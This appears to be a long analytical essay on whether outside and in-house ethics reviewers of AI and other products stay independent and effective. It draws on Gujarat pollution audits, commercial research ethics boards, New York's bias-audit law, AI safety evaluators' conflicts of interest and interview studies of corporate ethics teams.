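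The four companies are also unusual because they are large and famous, and they were working on subjects that attract reporters: weapons, medical records, sex and the politics of Google's staff. A start-up that ignores its adviser will rarely make the news. It is unclear how many other boards there are to compare them with. In 2018 DeepMind's reviewers knew of only one other arrangement like theirs, the Guardian Council at Yoti, a digital-identity company.

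The reviewers' second report comes closest to a useful record of how a company responds to its board. They returned to concerns and recommendations from the first year, printed many of DeepMind's replies and said where they were still dissatisfied. The report shows that DeepMind had appointed someone to manage patient information, was still paying its patient advisers in shop vouchers, and had not yet explained how it would make money. Few newspapers would print such details, but with similar reports from 50 boards, researchers could start to count how often companies take advice.

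## How do paid reviewers lose their independence?

Capture is the process by which a reviewer comes to serve the interests of the company it reviews. Unlike a board that the company overrules, a captured reviewer doesn't object in the first place. Capture doesn't require a bribe. Many ethical findings could reasonably go either way, so a reviewer who wants to keep a client can favour the convenient answer each time without writing anything they believe to be false.

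### How a client gains influence

Most commercial reviewers work for a client that chose them and pays them. Suppose the founders of the hiring-software company hire a consultant to review their product every year. If she reports that it treats women unfairly, they can hire someone else the next year without giving a reason. She knows this, so she is under pressure to report favorably even if they never threaten her.

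The founders can also shop for a lenient reviewer. Suppose each of ten careful consultants has a 10% chance of passing a bad product. If their mistakes are independent, founders who can try all ten have about a 65% chance of getting at least one pass, and outsiders may never hear about the refusals. Over time, shopping can also drive stricter consultants out of business, so the market can become more lenient even if no consultant lowers her standards.

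A client can mislead even an honest reviewer by controlling what she sees. AstraZeneca, for example, selected the projects for its own ethics audit.

The timing of a reviewer's access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes this problem in AI safety evaluation, where outside organisations test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Until recently, they often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and testing the model alone doesn't show whether the company's monitoring works. Apollo evaluates models and wants to do so from inside AI companies, so it benefits if people accept this argument, but the argument is still good. A reviewer with limited access can give the public a false impression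 of what she didn't see, even if she reports truthfully on everything she did.

Confidentiality agreements legitimately protect trade secrets and personal data, but they also make it easier for developers to shop for a favorable reviewer. A consultant who has signed one can't warn her successor that the founders dropped her after a bad report, or tell the public which files they refused to show her.

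The client may also be a future employer. A reviewer who hopes for a better-paid job at an AI company has a reason to be agreeable even before getting an offer. A reviewer who used to work for the client may end up reviewing her friends or her own earlier decisions. Banning all moves between reviewers and AI companies would exclude many of the people who understand these systems, because they learned about them by building them.

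Refusing payment only partly protects a reviewer's independence. An academic on an unpaid board may value the title, early access to products or data for her next paper, and the company can take all of these away. Unlike a paid consultant, though, she can resign without losing income.

### When leniency pays

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the financial pressure. Imagine that a reviewer has found a serious fault and cares only about money. She gains by leaving it out of her report if

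q × F × T > p × L

Here q is the chance that an adverse report loses the reviewer the client, F is the yearly fee, and T is the number of years she otherwise expects to keep the client. On the other side, p is the chance that somebody later traces the hidden fault to her, and L is what she would then lose in damages and other business.

Suppose a developer pays a reviewer £100,000 a year for five years, and an adverse report has a 40% chance of ending the contract at the start. Leniency then saves her an expected £200,000. If she has a 5% chance of being caught and would lose £2 million as a result, her expected loss from leniency is £100,000, so she is better off financially being lenient. If a third party assigned the reviewers and the chance of losing the work fell to 5%, leniency would save her only an expected £25,000 for the same expected loss, so she would be better off reporting honestly.

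Even if clients still chose their reviewers, honesty would pay better than leniency if the chance of getting caught rose above 10%. It would also pay better if reviewers could keep a client for no more than two years, because leniency would then save only £80,000. But a time limit helps less if the next client also wants a lenient reviewer, since a reputation for leniency then brings in work that the formula leaves out.

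For ethics reviewers, p is probably small. A rejected job applicant seldom learns why the software rejected her, let alone who reviewed it, and the reviewer can always say the founders made the final decision. L varies more. A new consultancy has little to lose, whereas a firm with hundreds of clients could lose many of them over one scandal. But the large firm may also sell the same client other services, and then it risks losing much more than the review fee if it displeases that client.

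### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The clearest test of these ideas comes from pollution control. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and send their readings to the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed scientific qualifications, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

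*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator, covering 473 plants. About half the plants stayed in the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

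Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often by giving a figure just below it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to make this false report. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut it most.

Some audit firms in Gujarat worked in both systems at once, and their reports were more truthful in the new one, where they had different incentives. This result, though from one place, counts against psychologists' suggestion that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial however hard they try.

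We can't tell from the experiment which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. In the model's terms, random assignment lowered q and the repeat readings raised p. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on each other. An assigned auditor whom nobody checks can still take a bribe or collect the fee without doing the work, and an auditor who needs to be hired again still gains from a reputation for leniency, even if somebody checks some of the readings. The researchers also have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that the accuracy payments helped.

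How much of this applies to ethics review depends on what a second reviewer could check. Pollution readings are easy to repeat, and in the new system half of the checks took place within ten days of the audit, using the same methods. But two ethics reviewers can disagree about whether equal error rates justify an uneven shortlist without either being lenient. Paying reviewers for agreeing with a second reviewer would mostly reward them for guessing the second reviewer's opinion.

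A check could still cover the factual part of a review. A second reviewer could run the same 400 CVs through the hiring software and see whether the first had reported the shortlists correctly. But better reports might not lead to better products, because a developer may be free to ignore an accurate and damning ethics report. The regulator in Gujarat, by contrast, could also close a plant or cut off its electricity.

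### Commercial research ethics boards

Commercial research ethics boards are a closer comparison because they make ethical judgements for paying clients. In the United States, a company generally needs approval from an institutional review board before it tests a drug or medical device on people. Most of these boards belong to universities, but independent ones charge for their reviews and have no tie to any organisation that conducts or sponsors research.

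The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested three independent boards with a fake study. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device for women recovering from surgery. One board called the device "probably very safe" and approved the study unanimously. It had believed a false statement that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the device, though a quick search would have shown otherwise. The other two boards asked for so much evidence that the investigators gave up. An employee of one later called the study "junk", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

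The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* names the first board as Coast IRB, and adds that the investigators had based the device on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn. The test doesn't show how common such boards were, because the investigators chose three with light paperwork. Two of the three behaved well, so taking a client's money need not make a board lenient, but a dishonest company would have needed only one lenient board, such as Coast, to get approval.

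The investigators also set up a fake board whose office was a mailbox, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new clinic for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made inquiries. These companies may have wanted only speed, but one was ready to rely on a board that didn't exist to protect its patients.

Coast, an institutional review board, stopped reviewing new studies that came under FDA rules and later closed, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). It lost its whole business after it was exposed, but exposing it took a congressional investigation and a fake company.

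Independent boards have since grown, from reviewing 25% of the drug research in the FDA's data in 2012 to 48% in 2021, though the pandemic may have raised the later figure by delaying research at universities and hospitals. Two firms with private-equity backing, WCG and Advarra, accounted for 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021. This concentration leaves companies fewer boards to shop among and makes each board less dependent on any one client. But most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that pursuing profit or speed might make such boards pay less attention to harm.

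Between 2010 and 2021, FDA inspectors reported the most serious class of violation in 7% of their inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% of inspections overall. This is only weak evidence that independent boards protect study participants less well, because inspectors check whether boards follow the regulations, and the resulting warning letters most often concerned inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. Neither of the two federal agencies in charge has assessed how well the boards' reviews protect participants.

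### The case for paid review

Emanuel, Lemmens and Elliot (2006) disagree about whether commercial boards are worse than university boards in *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?*, a debate published before the undercover test. Emanuel, a bioethicist, defends commercial boards, pointing out that members of university boards judge their own colleagues, that universities want the money and prestige that research brings, and that many academics treat the unpaid work as a burden. A later survey cited by GAO supports him on conflicts of interest. It found that 25% of university board members who reported such conflicts had voted on studies that involved one.

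Emanuel's evidence that commercial boards do good work is weaker. He writes that the FDA had sent one warning letter to a for-profit board and hundreds to boards at non-profit institutions. But non-profit boards are far more numerous, and later inspection rates favor them. He also claims that a federal office had brought in the commercial Western Institutional Review Board to re-review studies at universities. Shamoo and Woeckner (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, asked the office's director, who said it had never done so. Emanuel disclosed that Western's president had been his research collaborator.

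The firms have a stronger defence in how they are organised. Lestou, Ondrusek and Blajchman (2006) explain in *Research Ethics Boards* that the owners of their Canadian company do not sit on its board, and that members are paid for their time and gain nothing from an approval. Some of the American boards that GAO interviewed have similar rules, such as forbidding members to own shares in the firm. However, experts told GAO that there was little evidence that such recommended practices lead to more ethical decisions.

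Lemmens and Elliott (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, reply that the conflict of interest remains even if a board performs well, and is especially dangerous where clients can shop around. This seems right, because a rule that keeps salespeople away from board members protects them from pressure, but the review firm still needs clients and may decide not to reappoint a member who drives them away. Payment is still useful because it buys reviewers' time. DeepMind's health reviewers began without pay and soon found that they couldn't sustain the work. The danger comes mainly from letting the company under review choose whom to pay.

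Legal differences also limit the comparison with AI. A drug company usually needs a board's approval before it can start a trial. A developer of hiring software can often skip ethics review, so a strict reviewer risks losing the client even if she has no lenient competitors. In the model, that would mean a higher q. But a developer that hires a reviewer voluntarily may also be more interested in hearing criticism than one that needs approval.

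### Conflicts of interest among AI evaluators

In 2026 the independence of AI reviewers became a public issue, mostly about safety evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the evaluators' independence and their science. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. He gave METR, which evaluates AI models, as an example of who might do the work.

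In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it shared a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges praises METR's candour, but argues that METR would probably have to step aside if accountants' independence rules applied to it, and that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time. Friendship can make an adverse report just as unpleasant to write, although the formula above doesn't include it.

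Other critics object that some evaluators share the developers' outlook. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. That worry should make evaluators less lenient about those risks, but it might also lead evaluators and developers to overlook problems they both consider minor, such as unfair hiring.

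Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, looked at the funding and careers behind the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. One example is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation organisation Guidelight and was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. A past job like this doesn't show whether someone favours the company, since a former adviser may be its best-informed critic.

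The Forum has written rules on independence, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that they have large gaps. According to the post, the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, donors need not disclose their stakes in AI companies, and the rules don't address an evaluator's fear of not being invited back. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the company under review and offers him a job at four times his salary. The example is a fair test of the rules, but Bak-Coleman also calls the evaluations "clearly captured". Ties and loopholes can't establish that without evidence that an evaluator softened or left out a finding.

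The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no payment or reward contingent on their findings. These conditions would rule out the most obvious conflicts. But a company can still decline to renew a flat-fee evaluator's contract because of an unfavorable report, and it doesn't have to say why.

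Companies also still decide which assessors get access. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) had asked who would choose the watchdogs. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible but writes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September. Nobody had forced OpenAI to allow any access, so the assessors had little bargaining power.

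### Letting someone else choose and pay

One way to stop companies from taking a rejected study to another reviewer is to give each reviewer exclusive jurisdiction over a territory. Lemmens and Elliot describe how Basel did this with its ethics boards after a 1999 scandal over a company that was recruiting asylum seekers for drug trials. Some participants had received consent forms in languages they didn't understand, and the company's director was also the local director of the commercial board that had approved the research. The authorities also approved no commercial boards under the new rules, which Switzerland's highest court upheld.

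Emanuel favoured regional ethics organisations, so the two sides of that debate disagreed less about remedies than about the state of the existing boards. UAMS's *A proposal regarding IRBs* summarises a later proposal for publicly funded, non-profit boards. Any such monopoly leaves a researcher who has a slow or mistaken board with nowhere else to go, so it needs an appeals process.

An outside funder can have interests of its own. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which assesses AI in general, is supported by three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticize the panel for naming these donors without giving amounts, conditions or declarations of members' interests. They say these omissions are not evidence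 of capture. They recommend pooling donations, so that no donor's money corresponds to a particular piece of work, and creating a committee with rules for when members must withdraw. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the UN had acknowledged conflicts after an investigation into the panel's ties to people who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic.

AI developers could copy much of the Gujarat arrangement. For instance, twenty of them could each pay £100,000 a year into a fund that assigned reviewers at random and spent some of the money on repeat checks. But in Gujarat the regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit. If membership of the fund were voluntary, a developer that disliked its review could leave, and the fund would lose 5% of its income. This would give the fund's managers a reason to avoid strict reviewers. To remove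 that pressure, a law or an important customer would have to require the review.

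## When is a review only a box-ticking exercise?

A review is only a box-ticking exercise when the people involved complete its steps without letting it affect any decision. This can happen even if everyone is honest and the reviewer resists every pressure from her client.

Suppose the founders of the hiring-software company bring in an ethics consultant a week before launch, after their first customers have signed contracts. She works through a form with forty yes-or-no questions. One is whether the team has tested the software for bias. It has, so she ticks "yes". No question covers the cut-off score, which customers will set. She suspects that a high cut-off would shut out people with career breaks, and adds a note saying so at the end. The form goes to the office manager, who files it because investors like to know that a review took place. A year later, several customers are using high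 cut-offs, and nobody has asked the consultant back.

The reviewer came so late that acting on her note would have meant renegotiating contracts. She worked from a fixed list, so she tended to look for problems that somebody had already thought of, and because she came only once, she never saw the software in use. Her note reached nobody with authority over the product. The last fault is probably the worst, because the office manager would have filed away even an early, thorough and repeated review.

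A review becomes a box-ticking exercise when completing a fixed list of questions counts as finishing the review. Such a list is still useful because it stops a tired reviewer from forgetting an obvious question, and start-ups asked Digital Catapult's advisers for one.

Sociologists have tried to explain why organisations keep procedures that have so little effect. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many offices and procedures because governments, funders and the public expect a proper organisation to have them. Following the procedures strictly might get in the way of the work, so organisations keep them separate from what staff actually do, a practice known as decoupling. Lauren Edelman made a similar argument about American employers in 1992. The law banned discrimination but was vague about how to comply, so employers created equal-opportunity offices and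 policies as visible signs of compliance, whether or not their hiring changed.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, extended this kind of criticism to audits in the 1990s. Auditors can't watch everything an organisation does, so they check its internal controls, and the organisation learns to produce the records they want. AstraZeneca's ethics auditors worked in much the same way, reading documents and interviewing staff but not testing any AI systems.

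### New York City's bias audits

Nobody has counted how many voluntary ethics reviews are box-ticking. Better numbers exist for New York City's Local Law 144, although it requires a much narrower check than an ethics review. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to hire or promote people in the city have needed an independent bias audit of each tool every year. They must also post a summary of the audit on their website and tell applicants about the tool.

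The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". In the founders' test, their software shortlisted 90 of 200 men and 55 of 200 women, so the ratio for women would be 27.5% divided by 45%, or 0.61. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and requires no remedy, so an employer could publish the 0.61 and keep using the software. The audit would also leave out the software's equal error rates, which were why the founders accepted the uneven shortlist.

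For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched employers' websites in autumn 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. The rest did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether it meets any of these conditions, so two employers with identical software can reach different answers. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

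The audits that employers posted looked reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. An employer's lawyers might well recommend this, because Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case that relied on the published figures could cost far more. Employers with the worst results have the strongest reason not to post them.

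The law did affect at least one employer's decisions. The employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, to comply with the law.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. These were less flattering, and 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. The researchers were more troubled by how auditors had calculated the ratios. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Suppose another 100 people had applied through the founders' software without stating their sex. If all of them were women and the software rejected them all, the ratio for women would fall from 0.61 to 0.41. If it shortlisted them all, the ratio would rise to 1.15. Using extreme assumptions like these, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that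 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the applicants with missing data came from the same mix of groups as the others.

Some audits could not have detected bias because the auditors generated applicants' scores at random. The law lets auditors use test data when there is too little real data, so these audits completed every required step while revealing nothing about how the tool treats people. Employers may also pool their data with that of others who use the same tool, so an audit on one company's website may contain little or nothing about the cut-off that company uses. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

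The city's enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. Enforcement depended largely on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers on complying with such rules, so it has some interest in making the risk sound serious, but these figures are the comptroller's.

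Local Law 144 avoids two of the faults in the consultant's review by requiring yearly audits and public results. However, most employers rent their tools from vendors, on whom the law places no duties. The audit therefore comes after the main design decisions and goes to an employer who can stop using the tool but usually can't redesign it. Job seekers are also meant to act on the results, but even trained students struggled to find them. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate, which would take its checks beyond paperwork.

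### One approval or continuing review?

Research ethics offers some evidence on whether reviewers should check a project again after approving it, though it concerns protecting people in studies rather than people affected by AI products. *Ethical Challenges of New Technologies and Insights from Research Ethics Experts* (Lukaševičienė, Aliukonis and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 187 European specialists. On AI research in health, over 70% of those who answered said the main form of oversight was a single review before the project began. About 20% said monitoring followed approval. Only 41% considered the existing arrangements sufficient, and 73% thought continuous oversight was feasible. These are reviewers' opinions, and continuous oversight could be feasible but still not work.

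A single approval suits AI projects particularly poorly because the best technique may change after approval but before the study starts. A workshop at the University of Oxford in March 2024 recommended trying a "rolling review" for projects likely to change a lot. The university's committee is monitoring applications to see whether this would help, according to *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025).

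Visits to research sites in Uganda show how much can go wrong after approval. *Research site monitoring for compliance with ethics regulatory standards* (Ochieng, Ecuru and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 reports from visits to 40 projects between 2007 and 2010. The visitors, usually a team of three, read files, talked to staff and participants, and inspected clinics and laboratories. In 25% of the reports, an approval had expired while the study continued, and 36% recorded problems with consent, such as missing pages or unsigned forms. Eight of the 21 studies required to report serious medical events to the authorities had not done so. Only four of the country's 14 accredited ethics committees said they monitored the studies they had approved.

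The visits in Uganda also exposed mistakes in the original reviews. Many of the studies that gave participants too little for their time, meals or travel were following plans a committee had approved. A second review by the same committee, with the same questions, would probably have missed the problem again. Ochieng and colleagues included only visits with complete reports, so their percentages may not hold for Ugandan research as a whole.

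Repeated visits can also improve the paperwork more than the research. *Continuous research monitoring improves the quality of research conduct and compliance* is an internal evaluation of a programme that monitored projects by trainee researchers from 2017 to 2019. At the first visit, 43% of projects had their regulatory documents in order, and later 77% did. But the first figure was low partly because some researchers were still waiting for ethics approval, which they might have received without any monitoring. The monitors also faulted many files for having no table of contents. The rise to 77% doesn't show that the researchers treated anyone better.

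Shore (2024), an anthropologist and critic of university ethics committees, describes how a heavier review process can lead researchers to copy the stock phrases they think a committee wants, on forms that were once short and now often exceed 30 pages. When he proposed to interview politicians, judges and military officers about the role of the Crown, a committee asked how he would stop them from feeling coerced, though the interviewers were two academics and some master's students. The question makes sense for patients in a drug trial, but here it only produced a lengthy explanation. In Finland, by contrast, an early check found that his interviews posed no risk, and he had approval in under 15 minutes. Shore is drawing on his own experience and other researchers' complaints, which won't include the applications that went smoothly.

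Lukaševičienė and colleagues also warn that continuous oversight can become a formality, and they recommend matching the oversight to the risk. A quarterly form would not have helped the hiring-software consultant much, because she needed to see which cut-offs customers were using and tell someone who could change them.

An approval can also give the impression that a board checked something it didn't. American boards are supposed to make sure that a clinical trial has enough scientific merit to justify its risks. According to *Flying Blind*, board members have consistently told interviewers that they do not assess this systematically, some because they feel unqualified and others because they ignore the duty. Inspectors are unlikely to notice. GAO counted about 2,300 boards in the United States, and one of the federal agencies that oversee them aims to carry out only three or four routine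 inspections a year.

### A test for symbolic ethics offices

Outsiders can rarely see whether a review changed a decision. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, suggest finding out whether the company's ethics office has power. They argue that the office is merely symbolic if, and only if, it has none.

This account of power comes from organisation theory and has three conditions. The office must cope with uncertainty that matters to the company, such as how a new product will affect people and how regulators will react. It must be hard to replace, because few others combine ethical and technical knowledge with the ability to work with engineers. It must also be central, meaning its work connects with that of other departments and the company's main business would quickly suffer if that work stopped. An office needs to meet all three conditions to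 have any power, and it can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Biddle and colleagues think a company will depend on its ethics office in this way only under pressure. The pressure might come from customers and campaigners, from governments, or from investors and hard-to-replace employees who threaten to leave. Without that pressure, a company can close the office and carry on, as Google did with its outside council in 2019.

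To find out which kind of office a company has, an investigator would ask three groups of questions:

- **Is it a genuine ethics office?** Which values does it promote, and how does it turn them into specific requirements for developers? Can employees report problems to it in confidence?
- **Does it have power?** Do any projects need its approval, and has it ever refused one? Do other departments follow its decisions? What would go wrong for the company without it?
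- **What can it monitor, and who monitors it?** Are its budget and staff large enough? What information does it collect? Who can dismiss its members, and may employees criticise the company publicly?

The third group is there because a powerful office can still be part of ethics washing. It may be too small for the company, apply its principles only when convenient, or help cover up misconduct.

Biddle and colleagues add that a company that advertises its ethics has a duty to respond in good faith when people question its claims. If it stays silent or sends a link to its marketing, those people have reason to suspect ethics washing, though not proof. This rule does not extend to companies that make no such claims, so it would reveal little about a New York employer that has posted no audit, unless the employer also advertises its hiring as fair.

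Judging a company by how thoughtfully it answers a questionnaire seems fair, but a large company can easily pay somebody to write thoughtful answers, and the questionnaire could then become another form to fill in. Biddle and colleagues partly deal with this by suggesting that investigators also read internal records, observe the company at work, and see how it reacts when someone asks it to keep a promise.

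A bigger problem is that a company can depend on a review that has no influence on its products. In New York, an employer needs an audit before it may use a covered hiring tool, but it can ignore the result. Customers might also insist on an ethics office's signature before buying. The office could then be central, hard to replace and good at reassuring regulators, and still sign whatever the developers sent it. The questions about refusals and other departments' decisions are therefore more revealing than whether the company could manage without the office.

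### Applying the test to DeepMind's health reviewers

The questions were written for offices inside a company, but they can also be applied to DeepMind Health's panel of outside reviewers. The panel does moderately well on the first group of questions, since it made specific recommendations but could not set requirements for developers. It does very well on the third group because of its budget, access and freedom to speak, although DeepMind controlled appointments.

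By the standard of Biddle and colleagues, the review panel for DeepMind's health unit was merely symbolic because it had little power. No project needed its approval, DeepMind was free to ignore its recommendations, and the unit's work continued after the panel ended.

That verdict comes partly from applying the test to outsiders. Biddle and colleagues define an ethics office as a unit of the organisation, and list being outside the company among the reasons Google's council lacked power. But a reviewer who becomes central to a developer's daily work will soon be judging decisions she helped to make. The condition about being hard to replace suits outsiders better, since a reviewer whom the client can easily replace is under the financial pressure described earlier. Even so, a rule about who can dismiss her may protect an outsider, however many others could do the job. The test also gives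 little weight to publicity. DeepMind's reviewers could embarrass the company by publishing what they found, and this influence depended on readers rather than on the panel's place in the company's work.

The panel's record also supports the objection, which Biddle and colleagues consider, that their test is too demanding. Even if an office without power only puts up flyers about social responsibility, a researcher who reads one might think of a harm she would otherwise have missed. Biddle and colleagues accept that this could happen. They still consider such an office performative, but say the company is not necessarily guilty of ethics washing.

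This reply is hard to reconcile with their own definitions. They describe a symbolic office as one that does not actually promote ethical values, but an office whose flyers improve a design has promoted them. They also start from the idea that power is the ability to get people to do what they otherwise would not. If DeepMind set up its group of patients and carers because the reviewers pressed for more public involvement, the panel had some power in that sense, though it could not force DeepMind to comply. A developer can have a panel like this without ethics washing if it tells the public that the reviewers can inspect its work and publish their findings but cannot stop a product.

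## How does outside review compare with in-house teams and professional codes?

DeepMind's health reviewers could inspect the company and publish their findings, but they took no part in the daily work. Members of an in-house ethics team work alongside the engineers and can raise a problem on the day it appears, but they may not be free to tell anyone outside the company. Professional codes of conduct set duties for engineers, whoever employs them.

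### What employees can see

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) make a detailed case for checking products from the inside. An outside auditor usually can't see the training data or earlier versions, and can often only feed examples into a finished system and look at the results. Employees can examine everything before launch, when the company can still abandon the product. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google, so they knew what insiders could see, but their employer might also prefer to check itself.

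They propose an internal audit in five stages, and illustrate it with an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles:

- **Scoping:** the auditors write down what the booth is for, whom it might harm and which of the company's principles apply.
- **Mapping:** they find out who built each part, interview those people and list the ways the booth could fail. It might never take a picture of someone with autism who smiles differently, for example.
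- **Collecting documents:** they gather the records on the software and its data, and learn that 78% of the faces it learned from belong to people aged 45 or under.
- **Testing:** they try faces that are likely to confuse the software, and rank each failure by how likely and how serious it is.
- **Reflection:** they agree on repairs with the engineers, such as training on more varied faces or leaving the smile detector off until a customer turns it on.

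Raji and colleagues also imagine a client who wants software to screen for child abuse. In that case, the same process might lead the company to cancel the project. An outsider with access only to the finished photo booth could discover that it missed some people's smiles, but would struggle to find out why.

In-house reviewers can also stop a project that outsiders would never have heard of. *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires 'Iced Tea' and 'Lemonaid'* (Kahn, 2022) describes two committees at Google Cloud, one that examined general tools many customers might use and another that examined systems ordered by a particular customer. Google declined one customer's request for software that would judge how stressed callers were from their breathing and tone of voice, because the software might discriminate by race or ethnicity. This account comes from Andrew Moore, who ran that part of the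 business, and outsiders can do little to check it.

Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and that their work can turn into reputation management. Internal audits have helped control risk in finance, aviation and medicine, but companies in those industries also face legally required outside checks.

### What ethics workers say about their jobs

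Two interview studies suggest that in-house teams often lack the influence their position seems to offer. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight companies, five of which had at least 80,000 employees.

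Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that most of their coworkers were friendly and said they wanted to help. The trouble came from how the companies were run. Product managers had launch dates to meet, and an ethics review that came late could delay a launch. Companies rewarded staff for raising revenue or the number of users, but ethics workers could seldom quantify the harm they had prevented. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the friendships they relied on to get things done, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

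Academics had repeatedly criticised one part of a large company for racial bias in its algorithms. A director there told the researchers that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team. He said ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed.

In-house reviewers do not always get the access that Raji and colleagues consider their main advantage. One person told Ahlawat and colleagues that a product team would not provide a connection to the version customers would use, so the ethics team had to write its own programs to collect the product's output, much as an outsider would. Some product teams also hid their release dates from the people who were supposed to review the release.

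Measuring a problem was much easier than getting anyone to fix it. One ethics team built a fairness measure into its company's software for testing product changes, but product teams could proceed without acting on the result. Another company told an applied scientist who joined a major project three months before launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though it had clear ethics guidelines and a set release procedure.

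Legal risk was the most effective argument. If a company lawyer said the law required a change, the product team made it, even if executives disliked it. Ethics workers also got results by presenting a problem as a fault in the product. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product.

These tactics get some things done, but they don't address harms that are legal and don't hurt sales. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. A manager who worked on fairness said that when a fix carried no legal benefit and made the product perform worse, there was "virtually no way" to get it done. Harms to small groups also got less attention, because ethics workers had to justify their time by the number of users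 they helped. An in-house team at the hiring-software company might struggle to interest anyone in applicants with career breaks if those applicants made up 3% of the total.

Some companies in the study did better. They required a review before each release, along with the privacy and security reviews that engineers already expected. Senior managers read the documents closely enough to ask whether a team had picked flattering data, and product teams had to make the most important changes before launch.

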